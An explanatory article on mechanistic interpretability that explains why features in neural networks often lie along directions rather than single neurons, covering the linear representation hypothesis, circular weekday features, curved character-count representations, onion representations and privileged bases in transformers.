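# Finding feature directions in neural networks when neurons are not the features

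## Neurons, directions and bases

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. People design the procedure, but nobody writes down what the finished network computes or how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the numbers a network produces between its input and its output. Much of their work is identifying which properties of the input those numbers represent. Often no single unit of the network matches a property, which instead lies along a direction that mixes many units. There are several methods for finding such directions, some more than a century old and some from the past few years, and different methods can return different directions from the same data.

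### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input layer by layer. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for that input, called an activation vector. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate activation vector for every token at every layer. Just as two numbers specify a point on a plane, the several thousand numbers in a typical language model's activation vector specify a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, called the layer's activation space.

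A neuron is one hidden unit of the network and supplies one number in such a list. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the usual form of a layer as σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector b, and applies the same function σ to each entry of the result, where each entry is one neuron. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

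In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, the neurons are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write such a block as W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ turns the incoming vector h into a longer list, σ acts on each entry separately, and W₂ turns the list back into a vector of the original length. The neurons are the entries of the longer list. The weights in a neuron's row of W₁ determine which inputs activate it, and those in its column of W₂ form the vector it adds to the block's output, in proportion to its activation.

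That output is added to the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token. Attention modules, which carry information from one token to another, also add their outputs to it. Ignoring some rescaling, the residual stream at any layer is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier MLP blocks and attention modules. Later components take their input from this vector.

The entries of the residual stream are not neurons, because no unit applies a function σ to each of them. The computer still stores the vector as a list of numbers, one per axis. The neuron basis of a layer is the set of axes in which the computer stores that layer's activation vectors, with one axis for each unit or entry.

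### Features and distributed representation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and may use, for instance that the subject of a sentence is plural. This is a working definition, and researchers dispute what qualifies as a feature.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compared understanding a neural network to reverse-engineering a computer program without its source code. The engineer has to work out where one variable ends and the next begins in memory, and what each variable means. Until then the instructions make no sense either, since "add 5 to x" is meaningless to someone who does not know what x is. In a neural network, activation vectors correspond to the memory and weights to the instructions, so understanding the weights requires first breaking the activation vectors into features, parts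 that make sense separately.

A network would be easiest to understand if each feature had its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a scheme with one unit per entity a local representation. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. Their chapter appeared in the volumes on parallel distributed processing edited by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), which also included Paul Smolensky's chapter on the neural and conceptual interpretation of such models. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, called the activities of individual units "subsymbols" and argued that a large number of them are needed to play the role of one symbol in a conventional program.

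Training can produce a distributed code without anyone designing it. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, taught a small network facts about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 12 relationships such as "aunt". The input gave each person a separate unit, so it carried no information about what any two people had in common. The network then had to encode the 24 people in six units. Hinton trained it twice on 100 of the 104 facts, from different random starting weights. The network got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in the other.

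Several of the six units were interpretable. One separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation (with intermediate activity for the middle generation), and another tracked the branch of the family. A distributed code can therefore represent some features in single units. This was an easy case, however, because the network was tiny and Hinton shrank all the weights slightly after every update to make them easier to interpret.

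Olah calls a representation distributed when independent aspects of a thing lie along different directions. A model's word vectors might represent singular versus plural along one direction and large versus small along another. Rotating the whole space until those directions became the axes would leave the representation as distributed as before.

### Projections and changes of basis

A direction is a vector of length 1 in activation space. The direction (1, 0, 0, …) points along the axis of the first neuron. Most directions mix many neurons, with a different weight on each.

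Projecting an activation vector onto a direction means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Projecting (2, 1) onto (0.8, 0.6) gives 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. The result measures how far the activation vector reaches along that direction. Projecting onto a neuron's own axis returns that neuron's activation.

A basis is a set of vectors such that every point in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. Any two vectors in a plane form a basis for it, as long as they do not lie on the same line. A change of basis describes the same points with different coordinates, and it loses no information because it can be reversed. For example, the point (1, 1) has coordinates (1.41, 0) once the axes turn by 45 degrees. A property spread over two coordinates in one basis may therefore need only one coordinate in another.

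### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a network represents two features in a two-dimensional activation space where values can be negative, as in a residual stream. Feature A might be "the text is in French" and feature B "the text is about cooking". Each is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, and has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. When A is present, the network adds (0.8, 0.6) to the activation vector, and when B is present, it adds (0.28, −0.96). These two vectors, both of length 1, are the features' writing directions.

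The two coordinates of the activation vector are then

coordinate 1 = 0.8A + 0.28B

coordinate 2 = 0.6A − 0.96B

and only four activation vectors ever occur:

| Features present | Share of inputs | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Projection onto (0.96, 0.28) | Projection onto (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 81% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 9% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.936 | 1 |
| B only | 9% | 0.28 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.352 |
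| A and B | 1% | 1.08 | −0.36 | 0.936 | 0.648 |

Both coordinates respond to both features. The word for this is polysemantic, which describes a neuron or direction that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Yet the features are perfectly recoverable. There are two equations and two unknowns, and solving them gives

A = (0.96 × coordinate 1 + 0.28 × coordinate 2) / 0.936

B = (0.6 × coordinate 1 − 0.8 × coordinate 2) / 0.936

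To measure A, then, one projects the activation vector onto (0.96, 0.28) and divides by 0.936. This is A's reading direction, and it is about 21 degrees away from A's writing direction. A good measurement of A should not change with B, so the reading direction must be perpendicular to B's writing direction, (0.28, −0.96). In a plane, only one line meets that condition. If B's writing direction were different, A would therefore need a different reading direction, even if A's own writing direction stayed the same.

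The last column of the table shows the error from measuring A with its writing direction instead of its reading direction. The projection gives A − 0.352B, which is negative when only B is present and too low when both are. The opposite mistake is to use the reading direction to switch A on artificially. Adding the writing direction (0.8, 0.6) raises A by exactly 1 and leaves B unchanged, whereas adding the reading direction (0.96, 0.28) raises A by 1.07 and B by 0.38. Reading and writing directions coincide only when the features' writing directions are perpendicular, and here the angle between them is about 111 degrees.

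The same distinction applies to real language models. Levine illustrates it with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table …", paused at the last token. Projecting the activation vector onto one vector may show that the subject is plural, while adding another vector to it may make the model more likely to continue with "are" than with "is". A vector that works for one of these purposes may not work for the other.

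In the example, a threshold of 0.5 on coordinate 1 detects A only because A and B are always either 0 or 1. It stops working once features vary in strength. With B at strength 3 and A absent, coordinate 1 is 0.84, which is higher than its value for A alone, but the projection onto (0.96, 0.28) is still zero.

### Finding the directions, and knowing that they are right

Someone studying a trained network does not have the equations above. They can run inputs through the network and record activation vectors, which is like having the table's two coordinate columns without the column that names the features. From these vectors they have to work out both the writing directions and how strongly each feature is present in each input. Levine notes that good methods exist for the easier problem of finding the strengths when the directions are already known.

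The number of features is usually unknown and may exceed the number of dimensions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. The example has two features in two dimensions, so it has no superposition, but its coordinates are still polysemantic. A shortage of dimensions is therefore only one reason why features and neurons fail to align. Adding a third feature with its own writing direction would create superposition. Projection could then no longer read each feature exactly, because the reading direction would have to be perpendicular to the writing directions of both other features, and no direction in a plane is perpendicular to two different lines. To search for features in such cases, researchers use an overcomplete dictionary, a set of more candidate directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a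 small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of an overcomplete dictionary.

Even when a method returns a set of directions, it is hard to know whether they are the right ones, because many sets fit the same data. Any two directions that do not lie on one line form a basis of the plane, and any basis, including the trivial case of the neuron basis, can reproduce all four activation vectors in the table exactly. One could also describe the data with three features, "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together", the last of which contributes the vector (1.08, −0.36). This description fits every input with at most one active feature at a time, so by that measure it is simpler. Levine raises the same doubt about whether the directions found by sparse autoencoders are features that the network uses or just a new coordinate system that makes the activation vectors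 easier to describe.

Activation vectors alone don't show whether the network uses a feature, because that depends on what the later layers do with it. Suppose the later layers take their input only along (0.96, 0.28). An observer can still read feature B from the activation vector without error, but feature B has no effect on the network's output. To discover this, the observer has to intervene, which means changing the activation during a run of the model and checking whether the output changes. In this case, adding any amount of (0.28, −0.96) would leave the output unchanged.

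## Why features are often directions, and when they are not

In the two-dimensional example, each feature had a fixed writing direction, and the activation vector was the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. According to the linear representation hypothesis, trained networks represent features in the same way. In its weak form, the hypothesis is that some features correspond to directions. In its strong form, all of them do, so that every activation vector is approximately

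h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input and wᵢ is its writing direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, build their account of superposition on this formula, with more features than dimensions.

One clear counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is much harder to refute because other features may still have directions even if one does not. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, doubt that the weak form should be called a hypothesis. They counted 447 new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from two in 2022, and found that many assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods. In their view, a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the test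 data.

### One-dimensional features and linear features

The formula combines two claims, which Olah separated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that features are one-dimensional, so a single number gives the state of each. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. When two features are present, their vectors add, and when a feature becomes more intense, its vector gets longer but keeps the same direction.

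A feature can be linear without being one-dimensional. Suppose the vector for the day of the week lies in a plane, with the seven days pointing in seven directions around a circle. The network can still add this vector to the vectors of other features, and can still make it longer when the day matters more in the text. Each day is then a ray from the origin, and only a change of angle changes which day the vector represents.

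Olah considers linearity, the claim that features add and scale, more important than the claim that features are one-dimensional. Most interpretability work can continue with small changes if some features are multi-dimensional, but if features do not add and scale, researchers have to reopen basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

### Why a network might use directions

One reason is that MLP blocks and attention modules both take their input through linear maps. A neuron in an MLP block first projects its input onto one direction, given by its row of W₁, so a single neuron can detect a feature that lies along a direction. A neuron with weights (0.96, 0.28), for instance, would detect feature A of the example. If the network instead represented a feature by whether two coordinates have the same sign, no single projection would reveal it, and the network would need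 extra neurons to decode it.

Modules add their outputs to the residual stream, so when two modules each contribute a feature, their combined contribution is the sum of the two writing directions, each scaled by its feature's strength.

The output layer favours directions as well. To score a possible next token, a language model takes the dot product of the final activation vector h with a vector u for that token, which is the same calculation as in a projection. The softmax function then makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. For any two tokens, it follows that

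log [P("are") / P("is")] = h · (u_are − u_is)

The odds of "are" against "is" therefore depend only on the component of h along one direction. This is exact, but it doesn't show that plurality has a single direction, because the odds of "were" against "was" and of "have" against "has" could each depend on a different one.

### A formal account of linearity

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, worked out conditions under which such pairs share a direction. In their mathematical model, text depends on hidden binary concepts, such as royalty (royal or not) and gender (male or female). Each token corresponds to one combination of values, so "king" is royal and male. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open, as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The language model learns a vector f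 for each context and a vector g for each token, and computes probabilities from f · g as above. A concept has a linear representation if changing it alone always moves the token vector in the same direction, so that g("queen") − g("king") is parallel to g("woman") − g("man").

Their first theorem assumes that the model gives the same odds of female against male in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. The argument then takes a few steps:

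1. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are f · (g("queen") − g("king")), and the same formula holds for "woman" against "man".
2. By assumption, both equal the same constant for every such context.
3. Subtracting one from the other, the gap between the two difference vectors has a dot product of zero with every such context vector f.
4. The two difference vectors can therefore differ only along directions perpendicular to all those context vectors. Once those directions are removed, they are identical.

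The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent in the training data. Jiang and colleagues accept that it is too strict for real language, so their second theorem relies on the training procedure instead. Some contexts fix the gender and so rule out every token of the other gender. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors to bring the probabilities of the ruled-out tokens closer to zero. For each pair of tokens, this amounts to training a classifier to separate "female" contexts from "male" ones. In such problems, gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, converges to the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the context vectors, which are the same for every pair, so all the difference vectors become parallel.

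The proof covers a simplified part of training in which the context vectors stay fixed. Linear representations still emerged in simulations with randomly generated dependencies between concepts, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed some of the theory's predictions in the language model LLaMA-2. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the theory applies only to the last layer, whose vector enters the output formula directly. Researchers often look for features in earlier layers. The theory also assumes that every concept is binary, so it leaves out concepts such as the day of the week, which has seven values in a fixed order.

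### Evidence from analogies, probes and interventions

The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that king − man + woman was close to queen, as expected if many words share a single gender direction. The pattern is less general than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one test of analogies but less than 30% on a larger one. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B had linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. Analogies are evidence that some relations have a direction, but they only compare stored vectors, so they don't test whether a network uses that direction.

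A second kind of evidence comes from linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of an activation vector's entries. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a model that had learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves. According to Lee and colleagues, probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth layer. The first probes did poorly because they tested for the wrong feature, though their result alone would have looked like evidence against a linear representation. A successful probe shows that a linear map can extract the information from the activation vectors, but not that the network uses it.

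Interventions test this directly. Templeton and colleagues found a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing the activation along it made the model write about the bridge. This shows that the direction affects the output, but not that the feature is one-dimensional. In his discussion for Anthropic, Olah notes that a single ray of a multi-dimensional feature would pass the same tests, because it too has a fixed meaning. Probes and interventions along one direction are therefore evidence that features add and scale, but they don't establish how many dimensions a feature has.

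### Weekdays and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so they needed a test to distinguish a real two-dimensional feature from such a pair. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds of parts that exclude each other. Points spread around a circle fail both conditions because, whichever way the axes point, one coordinate narrows the other down to two values, and most points have both coordinates away from zero.

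Real data meets such definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely each candidate fit them. They computed how much information one coordinate carries about the other, minimised over all rotations, and the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line.

To find candidates in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they grouped sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that point in similar directions, then rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time. Weekdays and months each lay in order around a circle in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The GPT-2 groups for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score combining the two measures. The circle usually appeared in a group's second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a cone,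 which fits Olah's description of a multidimensional linear feature.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

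For the two stronger models, they fitted a linear map from the activation vector at the weekday or month token to a point on a circle. They moved that point to another day's position and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all prompts, which removed other traces of the original day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral 7B, they also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer changed with the point's angle. The model can therefore get the day it needs for the calculation from the plane of the circle alone.

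It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable ones, and could not tell whether their method had missed others or few exist.

### What a single direction recovers from a circle

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0). A method that looks for single directions might search for a "Monday" direction, or a direction along which the day number increases from 0 to 6. The table gives the results of both.

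| Day | Coordinates | Projection onto Monday's direction | Day number | Best linear prediction of day number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | −0.22 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.90 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.90 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.22 | 5 | 5.2 |
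| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.62 | 6 | 4.0 |

The Monday direction works as a detector, since a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Monday. But the projection is also fairly high for Tuesday and Sunday, and it cannot distinguish between them. Someone who looked only at this direction might conclude that it represents "near the start of the week" and would not discover the circle.

The prediction of the day number puts Monday between Wednesday and Thursday, even though it explains 66% of the variance and could be mistaken for a noisy linear representation. Searching for the direction of greatest variance does no better, because the seven points vary equally in every direction of the plane, so the direction it finds is arbitrary. The same search for two directions would recover the whole plane.

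Steering along a straight line also works poorly. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle, where the vector barely indicates any day.

### Between the points

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of steering in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each topic, they averaged the activation vectors that share an answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. (A manifold is a curve, surface or similar shape of any dimension.) They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

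Probability passed steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not adjacent, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the model's outputs differed from those it produces without intervention. The total difference for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. On average over the four tasks, it was 2.8 times as high along the line.

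The smooth transitions suggest that points between two days are also meaningful. Engels and colleagues had found a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Olah had given this kind of continuity as a reason to treat a circle as one multi-dimensional feature instead of a collection of one-dimensional ones.

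Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found evidence against it in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28, close to the output, where a gradual change in the activation vector leads almost directly to a gradual change in the scores. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2 of the same model, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days.

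They also looked for anything represented between the days on the circle. Clock times shifted the activation vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as much as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy". Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but moving it the same amount off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the circle. When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the vector moved inwards along one day's ray rather than around the circle towards the other day.

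Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states, one for each day of the week, arranged in a circle. The circular arrangement is real, and a method that returns one direction per day would miss the order of the states, though it would describe the states themselves fairly well. But weekdays are an easy case because there are only seven of them, and a quantity with many values might behave differently.

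*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to compare possible shapes for such quantities. The researcher specifies a shape by the distances it implies between labels. On a circle, for example, 31 December is close to 1 January. The method then looks for a linear projection of the activation vectors to three dimensions that reproduces those distances, and measures the mismatch on held-out examples.

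A circle fitted calendar dates best in most of the models tested. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, on which the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years. The best shape also depended on the question. When a prompt listed people with their birth dates and asked who was born in spring, the vectors at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of a circle. A feature may therefore have one shape where the date appears in the text and another where the model prepares its answer.

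In Llama 3.2 3B, adding noise to as few as two of the dimensions found by this method lowered accuracy, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses these dimensions, but noise would lower accuracy about as much whether or not the model relied on the circular shape. Tiblias and colleagues also found that several shapes often fit almost equally well, and their method can only compare shapes that someone has proposed.

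### Counting characters along a curve

The most detailed study of a curved feature is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026). It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the number of characters in the current line, a quantity with about 150 values. A language model needs this count to predict where lines end in the many documents that limit line width.

A linear probe can predict a feature accurately even when the feature does not lie along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. A probe can do this because the curve keeps rising along some direction in the six dimensions,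 however it bends in the other five.

They give two reasons why a curve suits the task better than a straight line. First, placing 150 positions on a straight line with a fixed gap between neighbours would require some very long vectors, and the rescaling steps in a transformer remove most differences in length. A curve can keep its points apart at similar lengths. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width. If both were single numbers, their product would grow with both and have no natural threshold at the end of the line of text. With several dimensions, an attention module can rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then largest just before the line of text is full.

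Gurnee and colleagues found attention modules that do this. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and for the matching width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. After one module's linear maps, the similarity rose to nearly 1, with the expected small offset. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the shape than noise experiments can give, because the calculation depends on angles along the curve. Interventions also supported this. Removing the six dimensions mainly harmed line-break prediction, and substituting in the average vector for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

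The exact shape is less certain. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a model's character counts with an idealised helix and obtained an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. Further training that pulled the vectors towards the helix raised the 0.69 to 0.93, but the closer fit did not make the model better at the task. After this training, the model misjudged line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 after training on the task itself, which raised the R² only to 0.73.

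### How a sparse dictionary divides a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the counting mechanism through a sparse dictionary of 10 million entries. Ten entries responded to the character count, each over a limited range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two were active at once. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes similar hill-shaped responses in publicly available models.

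We should expect a method that rebuilds each activation vector from as few dictionary entries as possible to place many entries around a circle. Two directions are enough to describe the circle's plane, but nearly every point on the circle would need both. With many entries, each point can use only the ones nearest to it.

For example, if a dictionary has ten entries evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a point on the circle midway between two neighbouring entries is 18 degrees from each. Using one of them leaves an error of 0.31, while using both, each at a strength of 0.53, reconstructs the point exactly. With 100 entries, the error from using only one falls to 0.03, so a second is hardly worth the added penalty. In this simple case, the number of pieces the circle is split into depends on the size of the dictionary and the penalty for active entries, because the circle has no natural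 number of parts.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the counting entries were more stable than this suggests. They reappeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split further by line width. The ten entries also closely reconstructed the curve of 150 averages, with slight kinks near the entries. The entries are therefore not wrong, but someone examining them one at a time would see ten separate range detectors and many interactions between them, when a single curve and a rotation describe the same thing more simply. To recover the curve, one has to group related entries, as Engels and colleagues did for the weekdays, or already know which quantity to look for.

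### Features stored by magnitude

Circles and curves contradict only the claim that features are one-dimensional. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an exception to linearity itself. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that process tokens one at a time and update a single activation vector with each. The networks had to take in up to nine random tokens, chosen from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order.

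In the smallest networks, a token has the same direction wherever it appears in the sequence, and the length of its vector encodes its position. If a and b are the directions of two tokens, the sequence "a, b" might produce a + 0.1b, and "b, a" would produce b + 0.1a. The network outputs the token with the largest contribution, subtracts that contribution, and repeats. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network removes one layer at a time. It saves space, since 30 tokens in nine positions would otherwise need 270 distinguishable directions. But a longer vector no longer means more of the same feature, because changing the length changes the position.

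Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations by trying to replace individual tokens in the stored sequence. The first gave each position its own set of dimensions, the second gave each pair of neighbouring tokens its own set, and the third adjusted tokens at the scale for their position. The table shows how often the network then repeated the altered sequence correctly.

| Size of activation vector | Separate dimensions per position | Separate dimensions per pair | Onion |
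|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the onion explanation works for the two smallest sizes. Linear and nonlinear probes also failed to decode the whole sequence at once from networks of size 64. The larger networks had room for separate dimensions and used them. The onion intervention succeeds in these networks too, so a successful intervention does not prove that the explanation it is based on is the only correct one.

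This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny and an onion representation only suits tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order. But language models have to fit a very large number of features into a limited residual stream, and the same shortage of space produced the onions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn onion representations too, but did not test this.

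## Why feature directions need not line up with neurons

Even a feature with a single direction may not have a neuron of its own. One possible reason is that nothing in the network favours the neuron axes over other directions. Another is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Training can also leave several features on one neuron even when the layer has enough neurons to separate them. The cause matters for the search because a change of basis can separate features that are merely rotated away from the axes, but it cannot give each of three features in a plane its own axis.

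### Changing the basis without changing the network

Suppose one module of a transformer adds the vector h = Ux to the residual stream, and a later module computes Vh. Take any invertible matrix M, and replace U with MU and V with VM⁻¹. The later module then computes

(VM⁻¹)(MU)x = VUx

which is the same as before. Every activation vector has changed from h to Mh, yet the network gives the same output for every input.

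In the two-dimensional example, M could be the matrix that solves for the two features, with rows (1.03, 0.30) and (0.64, −0.85). It turns A's writing direction into (1, 0) and B's into (0, 1), so coordinate 1 is now A and coordinate 2 is B. The angle between the two writing directions also changes, from 111 degrees to 90. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in whether their coordinates are polysemantic.

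Real transformers allow a little less freedom because they rescale the residual stream according to its length before each module takes its input. Most invertible matrices other than rotations change that length, so in practice the freedom is mainly limited to rotations.

The effect of a function that acts on each entry separately, such as ReLU, depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 90 degrees anticlockwise, we get (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). A layer has a privileged basis when the network's operations treat its axes differently from other directions. The neurons of an MLP block form a privileged basis, but the axes of the residual stream in principle do not.

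Training with ReLU can also favor features that align with neurons. If a neuron's input is A − B, its output is zero when both features are present, so the output shows neither. Separate neurons for A and B would avoid this loss. This effect does not guarantee alignment, and it is weak when A and B rarely occur together.

### Outliers in the residual stream

If the residual stream has no privileged basis, none of its coordinates should stand out. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers some do, with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream dimensions (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2023). In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value on at least one token in a test batch of about 131,000. A feature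 along a random direction would contribute only about 1/√1280 of its strength, or 3%, to a typical coordinate.

They also devised a test that needs no threshold. It uses excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy-tailed a distribution is and is zero for a Gaussian. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent draws from a Gaussian, and sums of scaled Gaussians are also Gaussian. If every feature had a random direction, the entries of an activation vector would therefore have an excess kurtosis of zero. The actual value was far higher, but it fell almost exactly to zero when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

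Elhage and colleagues then tested the possible causes in turn:

- **Normalisation.** The standard rescaling step, LayerNorm, depends slightly on the axes. A version without this dependence left the outliers in place.
- **Rounding.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make some axes preferable. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its performance, so the finished model did not depend on the axes.
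- **Training in a different basis.** They trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the modules. It performed as well as the original. The outliers disappeared from the residual stream but reappeared in the basis in which the modules did their calculations. When every module had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished.

The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights. Adam scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its updates depend on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. Elhage and colleagues did not regard this as proof that Adam was the cause. In a later experiment, a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam had no privileged basis in its residual stream, which supports the explanation.

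The outliers make a few coordinates unusual, but they are not evidence that those coordinates are features. The rotated models performed just as well, so the special axes seem to be a side effect of training and unnecessary for good performance in transformers.

### What identical behaviour says about representations

Some theorems establish how much of a representation a model's behaviour determines. Suppose two language models compute probabilities by the softmax formula, one from activation vectors h(x) and token vectors u, the other from h′(x) and u′, all with m entries. If they give identical probabilities for every token y in every context x, their log-odds against some reference token 0 must also agree:

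h(x) · (u_y − u_0) = h′(x) · (u′_y − u′_0)

Now choose m tokens for which the difference vectors u_y − u_0 are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix L, and the second model's corresponding vectors as the rows of L′. Then L h(x) = L′ h′(x) for every context, and because L is invertible,

h(x) = L⁻¹L′ h′(x)

A single fixed matrix therefore converts one model's activation vectors into the other's, a property called identifiability up to a linear map. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves this for a broad family of models, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) unifies several such results.

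The theorem assumes diversity, meaning that the models' vectors vary in all m dimensions, because otherwise L would have no inverse. The theorem also assumes that the two models' probabilities match exactly, which never happens when models are trained separately. Like the theory of Jiang and colleagues, it covers only the last layer. Within these limits, if a projection can measure a property in one model, some projection can measure it in the other. But L can rotate and stretch the space in any way, so the theorem does not determine a preferred set of axes, or even the angles between features.

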